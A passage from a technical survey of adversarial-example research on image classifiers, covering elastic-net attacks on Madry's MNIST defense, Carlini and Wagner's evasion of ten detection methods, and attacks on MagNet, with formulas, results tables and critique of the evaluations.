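Aleksander Madry's lab at MIT had published an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples and challenged others to attack it. The lab made the training examples with 40 steps of PGD, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and the challenge set the same limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made examples on three undefended networks of the same architecture at once and tested how many of 1,000 transferred to the defended one. EAD used β = 0.01, the best of the values they tried. The table gives success rates, with mean L1 and L2 distortions for the examples aimed at a chosen label:

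| Attack | κ | Any wrong label | Chosen label | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 10 | 4.9% | 1.1% | 34.2 | 2.48 |
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.21 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 30 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 68.1 | 4.86 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.18 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 50 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 |
| EAD | 50 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 |

At κ = 70, the success rate with a chosen label dropped to 67.2% for EAD and 34.8% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD, at its best setting for each goal, succeeded 99.9% of the time when any wrong label counted but only 68.5% of the time when the label was chosen, and its changes were much larger.

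At κ = 10, the L1 penalty clearly affects EAD's targeted success rate. When Sharma and Chen lowered the penalty's weight β from 0.01 to 0.0001, the rate fell from 27.4% to 1.4%, almost the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack's. Part of the gain at the higher β may come from the larger L2 distance.

The L1 penalty makes no visible difference at κ = 50, where EAD scores 98.5% with β = 0.01 and 98.7% with β = 0.0001. EAD's advantage there must come from something else, probably the optimizer. With the smaller β, its mean L2 distortion is 7.09, well below the 8.04 of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which minimizes only L2 distance. Adam apparently had not finished minimizing that distance after 1,000 iterations per value of c. This also supports the optimizer as the explanation for the 87.4% peak on the distilled network.

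Madry's lab trained the network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and claimed no robustness to larger ones. EAD's successful examples at κ = 50 change at least one pixel by almost the full range from black to white, so they don't contradict the robustness the lab measured.

Sharma and Chen reply that the limit of 0.3 is unrealistic, because an image can exceed it and still look almost unchanged. PGD examples within the limit, by contrast, show visible noise across the whole picture. They also tried to extend the defense by training the network against larger changes. With a limit of 0.3, the retrained network classified 98.16% of ordinary test images correctly, but with every limit from 0.4 to 1, its accuracy was either 11.35% or 10.28%.

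The paper's pictures, offered as evidence that the visual distortion is small, come from κ = 10, where most of the attacks fail. At κ = 50, the L1 distortion for attacks aimed at a chosen label equals that of switching about 93 of the 784 pixels from black to white, and the paper reports no test with human viewers. The failed retraining is also weak evidence. The two low accuracies exactly match those of a network that labels every test image a 1 and one that labels every test image a 7, so training had collapsed. At limits of 0.5 and above, collapse was unavoidable because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray. Only the failure at 0.4 is informative, and it may reflect the training method.

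The reply justifies testing a defense under more than one distance, but an attack that succeeds outside the limit does not disprove the original claim.

### Training on EAD examples

Chen and colleagues also used EAD to train a defense. They took 1,000 MNIST training images, made an adversarial example for each of the nine wrong labels, and added the resulting 9,000 images, correctly labeled, to the training set. They did the same with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with both sets together. The retrained networks kept at least 99% accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows the average distortion that each attack then needed:

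| Added examples | L2 needed by Carlini–Wagner | L1 needed by EAD (L1 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 14.11 |
| EAD | 2.47 | 17.04 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.47 | 15.49 |
| Both | 2.51 | 16.83 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time. Training on examples from either attack raised the required L2 distance by a quarter, and EAD examples gave more protection against EAD. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of examples complement each other, but combining them adds less than 2% to the L2 distance and slightly lowers the L1 distance compared with using EAD examples alone. The small gain in L2 distance could come from the combined set being twice as large.

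EAD has had more use as an attack. IBM's *EAD-Attack* code page lists later papers that turned it on other defenses, including MagNet.

### Stronger L1 attacks

Newer methods find smaller L1 changes with less computation. Matyasko and Chau's attack, PDPGD, also uses a shrinkage step, whose threshold includes the step size. Like the attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, it adjusts the weight on the loss during a single run instead of restarting for each value of c.

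Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, instead fix a maximum L1 distance and look for the most damaging change within it. Their attack, L1-APGD, takes account of the fact that no pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1. A steep gradient at one pixel is of limited use if that pixel is already almost white, so the best step spreads over several pixels. L1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all color values at once and makes its steps sparser as it proceeds. Croce and Hein combined it with two other attacks into an L1 version of AutoAttack. They compared this with EAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing a total change of 12. Some of the accuracies were:

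| Network trained against | No attack | EAD | L1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 changes | 87.1% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| L2 changes | 89.1% | 33.9% | 24.0% |
| L-infinity changes | 88.7% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

EAD ran 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c, while L1-APGD alone came within 0.2 points of the full AutoAttack result on these three networks with about 1,000 steps in total. EAD's error also varies between networks. On another network trained against L-infinity changes, EAD left 26.2% accuracy where AutoAttack left 8.3%, so using EAD alone can make a defense look about three times as robust as it is. The last row of the table also supports Sharma and Chen's broader point on a harder dataset, since training against L-infinity changes gave almost no protection against L1 changes of this size.

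*AttackBench* ranks EAD fifth among L1 attacks on both of its datasets. On CIFAR-10, where 100% stands for the best result of all attacks combined, EAD scored 70%, L1-APGD 90.9% and PDPGD 93.2%. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where EAD scored 90.7%, PDPGD 97.3% and APGD 98%. EAD's score also depends on the implementation. Its 70% on CIFAR-10 came from the Foolbox library, while the version in the ART library scored 53.3% and found no adversarial example for about 15% of the images.

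## Breaking ten detectors

The inventors of defensive distillation wanted a network to label adversarial images correctly. By early 2017 no defense had achieved this against strong attacks, so several research groups tried to detect and reject such images instead, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner studied the first seven papers on detection, which propose ten methods, and evaded all ten.

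A detector only has to flag an altered image, not work out what it really shows. The system can then fall back on something safer. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggest that a face recognition system could ask a person to check an identity, and that a partly autonomous machine could request human control.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that detection must be possible. They reason that adversarial images can't follow the same distribution as the training images, because the network would then label them correctly, and that a statistical test can tell any two distributions apart given enough samples. But the argument gives no limit on how many samples are needed, and a defender usually has to judge one image at a time. It also depends on the distribution of adversarial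 images staying fixed, and an attacker who knows the test can produce different images.

### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker runs the ordinary attack on the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters and designs an attack for it.
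- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker relies on transfer from a substitute trained on similar data.

The limited-knowledge test is informative only for detectors that pass the zero-knowledge test and fail the perfect-knowledge test. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attacker's images has already failed, and one that stops a well-designed perfect-knowledge attack will also stop the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows less.

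All the attacks target a chosen label and minimize L2 distortion. Without a detector, the average distortion was 2.05 on an MNIST network with 99.4% accuracy and 0.169 on a CIFAR-10 network with 91.5% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network followed the design used by Metzen and colleagues.

### Adding a detector to the attack

The L2 attack works on a single list of logits, but a classifier with a separate detector has two outputs. The classifier gives N logits, Z_F, and the detector gives one number, Z_D, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combine them into a function G, which keeps the N logits and adds an extra class for flagged images, with the score

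$$G_{N+1}=(1+Z_D)\cdot\max_{j\le N} Z_{F,j}$$

When Z_D is positive, the extra class should score higher than every ordinary class, and when Z_D is negative, it should score lower than the top one. Here is a check with three ordinary classes:

| Classifier logits | Z_D | Score of extra class | Highest class in G | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 0.5 | 9 | extra | yes |
| (2, 4, 6) | −0.5 | 3 | third | yes |
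| (−5, −3, −1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | third | no, the detector flags it |
| (−5, −3, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | extra | no, the detector accepts it |

G gives the wrong answer in the last two rows because the top logit is negative. Multiplying −1 by 1.5 lowers it, and multiplying it by 0.5 raises it, the reverse of what happens to a positive number. The method works only when the top logit is positive, a condition Carlini and Wagner don't mention. Training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Scoring the extra class as max Z_F + Z_D would avoid the problem, since that sum exceeds the top logit exactly when Z_D is positive.

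The attack then minimizes the margin loss on G, as if G were an ordinary network. Suppose the target class t already has the classifier's highest logit but the detector still flags the image. With κ = 0, the loss is

$$(Z_D+1)\,Z_t - Z_t = Z_D\cdot Z_t$$

In the first row of the table, with the third class as the target, this is 0.5 × 6 = 3. For a positive Z_t, it reaches zero when the detector stops flagging the image. A loss of zero therefore means the image has the target label and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the logits, so they can still use a single trade-off constant c.

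### Networks trained to recognize attacks

Grosse and colleagues added an extra class to the classifier. They trained a network, made adversarial examples from its training images, and trained a new network on both sets, labeling all the adversarial examples as the extra class. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to separate clean images from adversarial ones.

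Gong and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers. They also applied the fast gradient sign method to adversarial images a second time, to fool the detector, but it still flagged all of them. But on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on fast gradient sign images with ε = 0.03 recognized 99.97% of such images and only 0.3% of those with ε = 0.01. A detector trained on large changes can evidently miss small ones, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

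Carlini and Wagner trained both kinds of detector on examples from their own attack. On MNIST, the extra class caught 98.5% of new zero-knowledge examples and the separate network caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

The perfect-knowledge attacks always succeeded. The network with the extra class already has N + 1 logits, so the attack ran on it directly. The average distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.26, an increase of 10%. Against the separate detector, the attack used G, and the average distance rose to 2.31, an increase of 13%. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%.

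In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker and the defender each trained a network on half of the MNIST data. Examples made on the attacker's network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. Without any defense, the success rate was also 98%, at an average distance of 5.1. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, though these take more computation.

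Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the inner layers of the classifier so it could use features the classifier had already extracted. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it detects 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples. Against their own attack, the best version they managed to train caught 81% of the adversarial images and flagged 28% of the clean ones. With G, the attack evaded the detector completely, and the average distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.227 changes each color value by only about one brightness level.

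Metzen and colleagues had already beaten this version of their own detector. They used a gradient-sign attack in which each step combined the classifier's gradient with the detector's. With changes of at most one brightness level, it pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing. They then trained a hardened detector on such examples, generated afresh throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. Carlini and Wagner report no attack on the hardened version, so the 34% figure doesn't apply to it. Still, its 70% is not strong evidence of security, since guessing would give 50% and the attack used to test it was simple.

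### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most variation to least. It then describes each image by one coefficient per direction. An MNIST image has 784 coefficients, and the last ones normally carry almost no information.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images have unusual values in those last coefficients. They divided each coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images, then measured the variance of the last ones (from the 700th onward on MNIST). On MNIST, this variance separated clean and adversarial images perfectly. For every image made with the fast gradient sign method, it was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

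The figure of 10 billion probably comes from a peculiarity of the data. MNIST digits sit in a blank frame, so pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 components consist mainly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Attacks usually brighten some of those pixels slightly, and dividing even a faint change by a standard deviation close to zero produces an enormous score.

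CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the clean images and their adversarial ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good results on CIFAR-10 too, with a random adversarial image from an iterative attack scoring higher than a random clean one 92.8% of the time. But in a related experiment they ran, a similar attack made changes with an average L2 distance of 0.43, more than twice what the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on the CIFAR-10 network it was tested on.

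Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added penalties to the attack's loss that grew without limit as the variance approached the edge of its normal range. This attack found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which Hendrycks and Gimpel took as a sign that evasion is difficult. Carlini and Wagner avoided the penalties by letting the attack change only the first K coefficients. This left the later coefficients, and therefore the detector's score, unchanged, and the detector missed the resulting images.

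In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed training the classifier on only the first K coefficients, so that changes to the others have no effect. This defense doesn't flag any inputs. Unlike most of the other groups, they tested it against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and against attackers who knew about the defense. They reported that a successful attack needed changes up to five times as large.

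Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such MNIST classifiers, with K between 9 and 784. The most robust kept 25 coefficients and took nearly three times as much distortion to attack as the one that kept 784. But all 26 were fully connected networks, which don't use the arrangement of the pixels. Almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to attack than the best of them and also more accurate (99.5% versus about 97%).

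To separate the effect of the defense from that of the architecture, Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its first K coefficients, rebuilt an image from them, and gave it to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than one without the reduction. The defense therefore seems to make up for a weakness of fully connected networks. This comparison doesn't address the gains that Bhagoji and colleagues also reported for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

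Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA inside the network. For each convolutional layer, they trained a linear classifier on statistics of the layer's outputs, such as average PCA coefficients, extreme values and percentiles. They ran the classifiers in sequence, accepting an image as soon as one classifier judged it normal and passing the rest to the next layer's classifier. On ImageNet pictures altered with L-BFGS, the sequence was right 90.7% of the time for one network and 83.4% for another.

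Li and Li had first built a detector from the last principal components of a single layer. It was over 99% accurate, but they dropped it because an attacker who knew about it could erase the traces it relied on. Carlini and Wagner later beat Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector this way. Li and Li expected their new statistics to resist gradient attacks because they are not differentiable. That reasoning is doubtful, since the maximum and percentiles of a list have gradients almost everywhere.

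Carlini and Wagner didn't need to test this, because the unmodified attack was enough. At the first layer, the detector had a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. For the whole sequence, the false positive rate rose to 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These last figures can be read in two ways, and the sequence is useless under both. Carlini and Wagner write that the sequence accepts an image only if every layer does, in which case it rejects nearly all clean images. Under Li and Li's actual rule, one layer's approval is enough, and if "positive" then means "judged normal", the sequence accepts nearly all adversarial images.

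### Comparing distributions

The second method from Grosse and colleagues compares two batches of images. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two batches' average values under any function from a fixed family. It then shuffles the images between the batches many times. If the shuffled batches almost never differ as much as the original ones, the original batches probably come from different distributions. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 fast gradient sign images or 100 JSMA images for reliable detection.

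The MMD test assumes, generously, that the defender has a large batch containing only adversarial images. Even with such a batch, it failed to detect 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner conclude that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant changes, since MMD is among the most powerful tests available. But the trained detectors recognized 98% of the attack's MNIST images, so the distributions of adversarial and normal images clearly differ. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that MMD isn't sensitive to this difference when applied to raw pixels, as Grosse and colleagues do.

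Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compare images by the output φ of the network's last hidden layer instead of by their pixels. If the network assigns an image x to class t, their kernel density estimate measures how close x is to the training images X_t of that class:

$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

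The constant σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The detector flags images with a low density. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the density grow with distance.)

The method detects the unmodified attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had tested a version of the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 92.4% of the adversarial images had a lower density than the originals. But those images had an average L2 distortion of 2.70, many times what the L2 attack needs, so they were probably much easier to detect.

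To evade the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss:

$$\text{minimize } \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big),\qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x')-\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

Here ℓ is the margin loss, and ε is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The second loss is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images.

The logarithm serves the same purpose as logits in the original attack. Suppose there is only one training image, and its squared distance from x' is 40σ². The density is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and its slope is just as small, so the optimizer gets almost no guidance. The negative logarithm is 40, and it falls by 1 whenever the squared distance falls by σ². If ε is 5, the second loss starts at 35 and drops steadily to zero as x' approaches the training image.

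The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then uses it as the starting point for the combined problem, so that each of the two phases can have its own c. To save time, the attack initially estimates the density from 100 random training images instead of the full set. The average distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people can begin to notice the changes. A limited-knowledge attacker did equally well with 5% of the training data while the defender used the other 95%.

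### Dropout

Feinman and colleagues also proposed measuring how much the network's answer varies when parts of it are missing. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons. If it stays on afterward, each pass through the network gives slightly different probabilities F_r(x). Over L passes, the uncertainty is

$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

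This is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If every pass gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the passes give (1, 0) and half give (0.8, 0.2), U is 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as the threshold τ on MNIST, with 30 passes. The detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images while flagging fewer than 1% of clean ones. It caught 75% of the images from the unmodified Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

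Their first adapted attack used G again, with U(x) − τ in place of Z_D, but the detector still caught 60% of the images because U depends on probabilities, so no single c works throughout the search. The threshold also limits the attack. U can't go below 0, so the extra class always scores at least 98% of a positive top logit, and the target can never gain more than a narrow lead.

The attack that worked leaves U out of the loss altogether. Carlini and Wagner fixed K random patterns of missing neurons, which gave them K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the margin losses:

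$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If the target's logit is 3 below the largest logit on one network and is the largest on all the others, the sum is 3 and its gradient comes only from that one network. The loss is zero when every sampled network assigns the target label. With enough samples, a new random pattern will very probably give the same label.

The networks can agree on the label and still produce a high U. With two classes, if half the networks give the target a probability of 0.55 and the other half give it 0.95, U is 0.08, four times the threshold. Requiring a lead of κ on every network solves this, because it brings all the probabilities close to 1. Feinman and colleagues' measurements had already shown that the detector is weak against very confident examples. When they kept an iterative attack running well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of its images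 had a higher uncertainty than the originals.

The summed loss fooled the dropout detector 98% of the time. The average distortion was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a fivefold increase. The density detector required a distortion of 3.81, although they call 3.68 the largest that any of the ten defenses required. When the attacker and defender trained on different subsets of MNIST, 90% of the examples transferred, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

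### Blurring

Li and Li's second defense replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before classifying the image. Like the defense from Bhagoji and colleagues, it aims to restore the correct label rather than flag the image as adversarial, an idea that MagNet later developed further. Li and Li called their experiment overly simplistic, but the averaging raised the share of altered ImageNet pictures with the correct class among the top five answers from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered pictures.

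Blurring also neutralized 80% of the low-confidence examples that Carlini and Wagner made without accounting for it. Examples that survived blurring needed about three times the distortion. An attacker who knows about the filter can run the attack on the combined function F(blur(x)), because averaging over a block is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights. This doesn't increase the average distance.

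If an attack brightens one isolated pixel by 0.09, the filter spreads the change over nine pixels, leaving only 0.01 in each. If it brightens a whole region by 0.01, the interior keeps the full change. An attack whose gradient accounts for the filter can therefore favor smooth changes instead of wasting distortion on isolated ones, as an attack that ignores the filter does.

### The ten results

In the table, "caught" is the share of adversarial images that the detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean images it flagged. The distances are average L2 distortions.

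| Method | Unmodified attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught with 40% false alarms | Always succeeds. MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Separate detector network | MNIST: 98% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught with 40% false alarms | Always succeeds. MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
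| Last principal components | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades by leaving those components unchanged |
| Classifier on few components | Not reported | MNIST: up to 3 times the distance, but less than for an undefended convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Not reliably detected on either dataset | Not needed |
| MMD test | Not detected on either dataset | Not needed |
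| Kernel density | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 75% caught. CIFAR-10: 95% caught | 98% success. MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68. CIFAR-10: 1.1, about 5 times as far |
| Blurring | 80% of low-confidence examples lose their effect | No increase in distance |

### When a detector counts as broken

Carlini and Wagner consider a defense broken if an attacker who knows about it can still produce the chosen label with changes that people don't notice. By that standard, dropout fails on CIFAR-10. A distance of 1.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each color value by about five brightness levels, and they describe the changes as entirely imperceptible. They support this with printed examples and report no test with viewers.

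Dropout did well by the measure Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016, the size of the smallest change that works. It increased that distance fivefold, far more than any other method did on CIFAR-10. The exact increase is uncertain, because a factor of five implies an undefended distance of about 0.22, while the only CIFAR-10 baseline they give is 0.169, for a different defense's network. The distances with and without dropout are also both upper bounds, so a better attack might narrow the gap. Still, an attacker limited to an L2 distance of 0.5 would probably fail on most images, so the detector would look robust under that limit.

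Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this. They call dropout the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken" and randomization the most promising direction for future work. They think randomization helps because an attacker who can't predict the random pattern needs an example that fools many different networks, which is about as hard as making one that transfers. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. That result is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which says that the two best defenses help only on simple datasets.

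Later authors have sometimes overstated the result. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes detection by kernel density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of the ten approaches, but kernel density doesn't work on CIFAR-10 at all. Feinman and colleagues recommended combining the two scores, but Carlini and Wagner tested each separately, so their study doesn't show how hard the combination is to evade.

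### Recommendations for testing a defense

Carlini and Wagner first recommend testing with the strongest attacks known. Detectors that catch nearly every fast gradient sign or JSMA image often miss images from a stronger attack. They also recommend showing that an attacker who knows about the defense fails. To do this, the tester should construct a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools both the classifier and the detector, and minimize it with a strong iterative attack. The result can depend heavily on the choice of function. Had Carlini and Wagner stopped after G failed against the dropout detector, they would have reported that it still caught 60% of an informed attacker's images.

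Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to report false positive rates as well as detection rates, and at least to give the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial. The detector on inner layers, which catches 81% of adversarial images and flags 28% of clean ones, would raise 81 correct alarms and 27,972 false ones. If it still caught 81 but flagged only 1% of clean images, it would raise 999 false alarms, about 12 for each correct one. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) finds that false positives are still a problem, with a detector for particle physics data wrongly flagging about a fifth of clean events at strict settings.

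The remaining recommendations are to use datasets besides MNIST and to publish the code. Carlini and Wagner write that most of the papers they studied follow none of their advice. That is too harsh, since all seven include data other than MNIST, although Grosse and colleagues and Bhagoji and colleagues used no other image dataset. Several teams also tried to attack their own defense, but usually the attack was weak or the researchers took its failure as evidence of security.

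Carlini and Wagner's study is limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas Li and Li designed their detector for ImageNet, and Metzen and colleagues also tested theirs on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner point out that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, but this doesn't show whether the altered pictures are as hard to detect.

They also had to rewrite seven of the ten defenses because the original code wasn't available. A poor copy would be easier to break than the original. They found the detector on inner layers very difficult to train, but their copy performed as expected against simple attacks, as did their versions of the extra class and the separate detector. They released their code on the page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*, so others can check the copies.

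### Is detection easier than classification?

The ten failures don't show that every detector must fail, but a later proof casts doubt on the idea that detection is easier than classification. Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* how to turn any robust detector into a classifier that is robust at half the distance.

Suppose a classifier and detector together are robust up to distance ε, meaning that the detector accepts an original image x and rejects every image within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong. Given an altered image y within ε/2 of x, a new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The search always finds one, because x itself is close enough. Any image it finds is within ε of x and was accepted by the detector, so its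 label must be correct.

Searching every image within that distance would take far too long, so the construction is only useful for checking claims. If a detector withstands changes of 8/255 per color value, there must also be a classifier, however slow, that withstands 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Such a slow classifier could exist, so this doesn't disprove the claims, but a weak evaluation is a more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

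## Breaking defenses that clean the input: MagNet, APE-GAN and noise training

MagNet and APE-GAN, two defenses from 2017, use neural networks to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. A third defense instead trains the classifier on noisy images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

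### How MagNet works

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) relies on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input. Meng and Chen train theirs only on unaltered images. They assume that such images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and that an autoencoder learns to copy only images from that part. It should copy an ordinary digit almost perfectly, and its copy of an altered digit should look more like an ordinary one.

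A MagNet detector measures the distance between an image x and the autoencoder's copy of it, AE(x), and rejects the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejects at most 0.1% of ordinary images. A reformer then replaces every accepted image with its copy, and the classifier labels the copy. The reformer is meant to remove changes too small for the detector to catch. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x). These detectors divide the logits by 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities, because otherwise the top probabilities for both images are often so close to 1 that the difference disappears.

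MagNet did very well against an attacker who didn't know about it. Meng and Chen ran the untargeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on the undefended classifier, and MagNet rejected or correctly labeled 99.5% of the resulting images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Raising the confidence parameter κ barely helped the attacker. MagNet still rejected or correctly labeled over 99% of the images on MNIST for every κ up to 40, and over 80% on CIFAR-10 for every κ up to 100.

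Meng and Chen claim that MagNet withstands a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the design and the training data but not the parameters. They don't claim that it withstands an attacker who also knows the parameters. When they attacked the classifier and a reformer together, every example succeeded. To make the defense hard for a limited-knowledge attacker to predict, they borrowed an idea from cryptography, where security depends on a secret key. They trained eight autoencoders with a loss that rewards differences among them, and picked one at random as the reformer.

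In Meng and Chen's test of this idea on CIFAR-10, examples made on one autoencoder nearly always fooled that autoencoder, but fooled each of the others less than 10% of the time. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy stayed above 80%. This is about as expected, since the defender picks a different autoencoder from the attacker's seven times out of eight and then classifies about 92.5% of the images correctly, for a total of 81%. The attack was weak, though, because it used κ = 0 and so stopped as soon as it had fooled a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen had removed the detectors because the standard attack can't handle them, and they thought it unfair to use a higher κ without the detectors in place.

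### Attacking a copy of the defense

Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used, and looked for images that fooled all of their copies at once:

$$\text{minimize } \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell_c(x')+d\cdot\ell_d(x')$$

$$\ell_c(x')=\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\;-\kappa\Big),\qquad \ell_d(x')=\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\;0\big)$$

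The first loss sums the margin loss over the reformers R_j. The second adds a penalty for each detector whose score D_j is above its threshold τ_j. The first is computed from logits and the second mostly from reconstruction errors, so each has its own constant. The attack finds the two constants, c and d, at the same time by binary search.

Suppose κ is 1 and there are three reformers. The target class leads by 3 logits after the first reformer, leads by 0.5 after the second, and trails by 2 after the third. The three loss terms are then −1, −0.5 and 2. The first term is at its floor and has no gradient, while the other two still push the image toward the target class. A detector with a score of 0.07 and a threshold of 0.05 adds 0.02 to the second loss, and this term shrinks to zero as the attack lowers the score to the threshold.

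To help the examples transfer to the defender's autoencoders, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 instead of 0. They also made their own detectors stricter than the real ones, with thresholds that reject 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%.

The attack produced the chosen label for 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 without a defense to 2.25 on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A distortion of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by about two brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected that tuning them would lower the distortion.

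This result also shows a weakness in Carlini and Wagner's earlier advice. In 2016 they recommended testing defenses with high-confidence examples made on an undefended network. MagNet passes that test on MNIST at every κ that Meng and Chen tried, but it fails almost completely against examples made on a copy of MagNet. Carlini and Wagner later advised researchers who assume a limited-knowledge attacker to make the examples on a copy of the defense.

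### Elastic-net examples against MagNet

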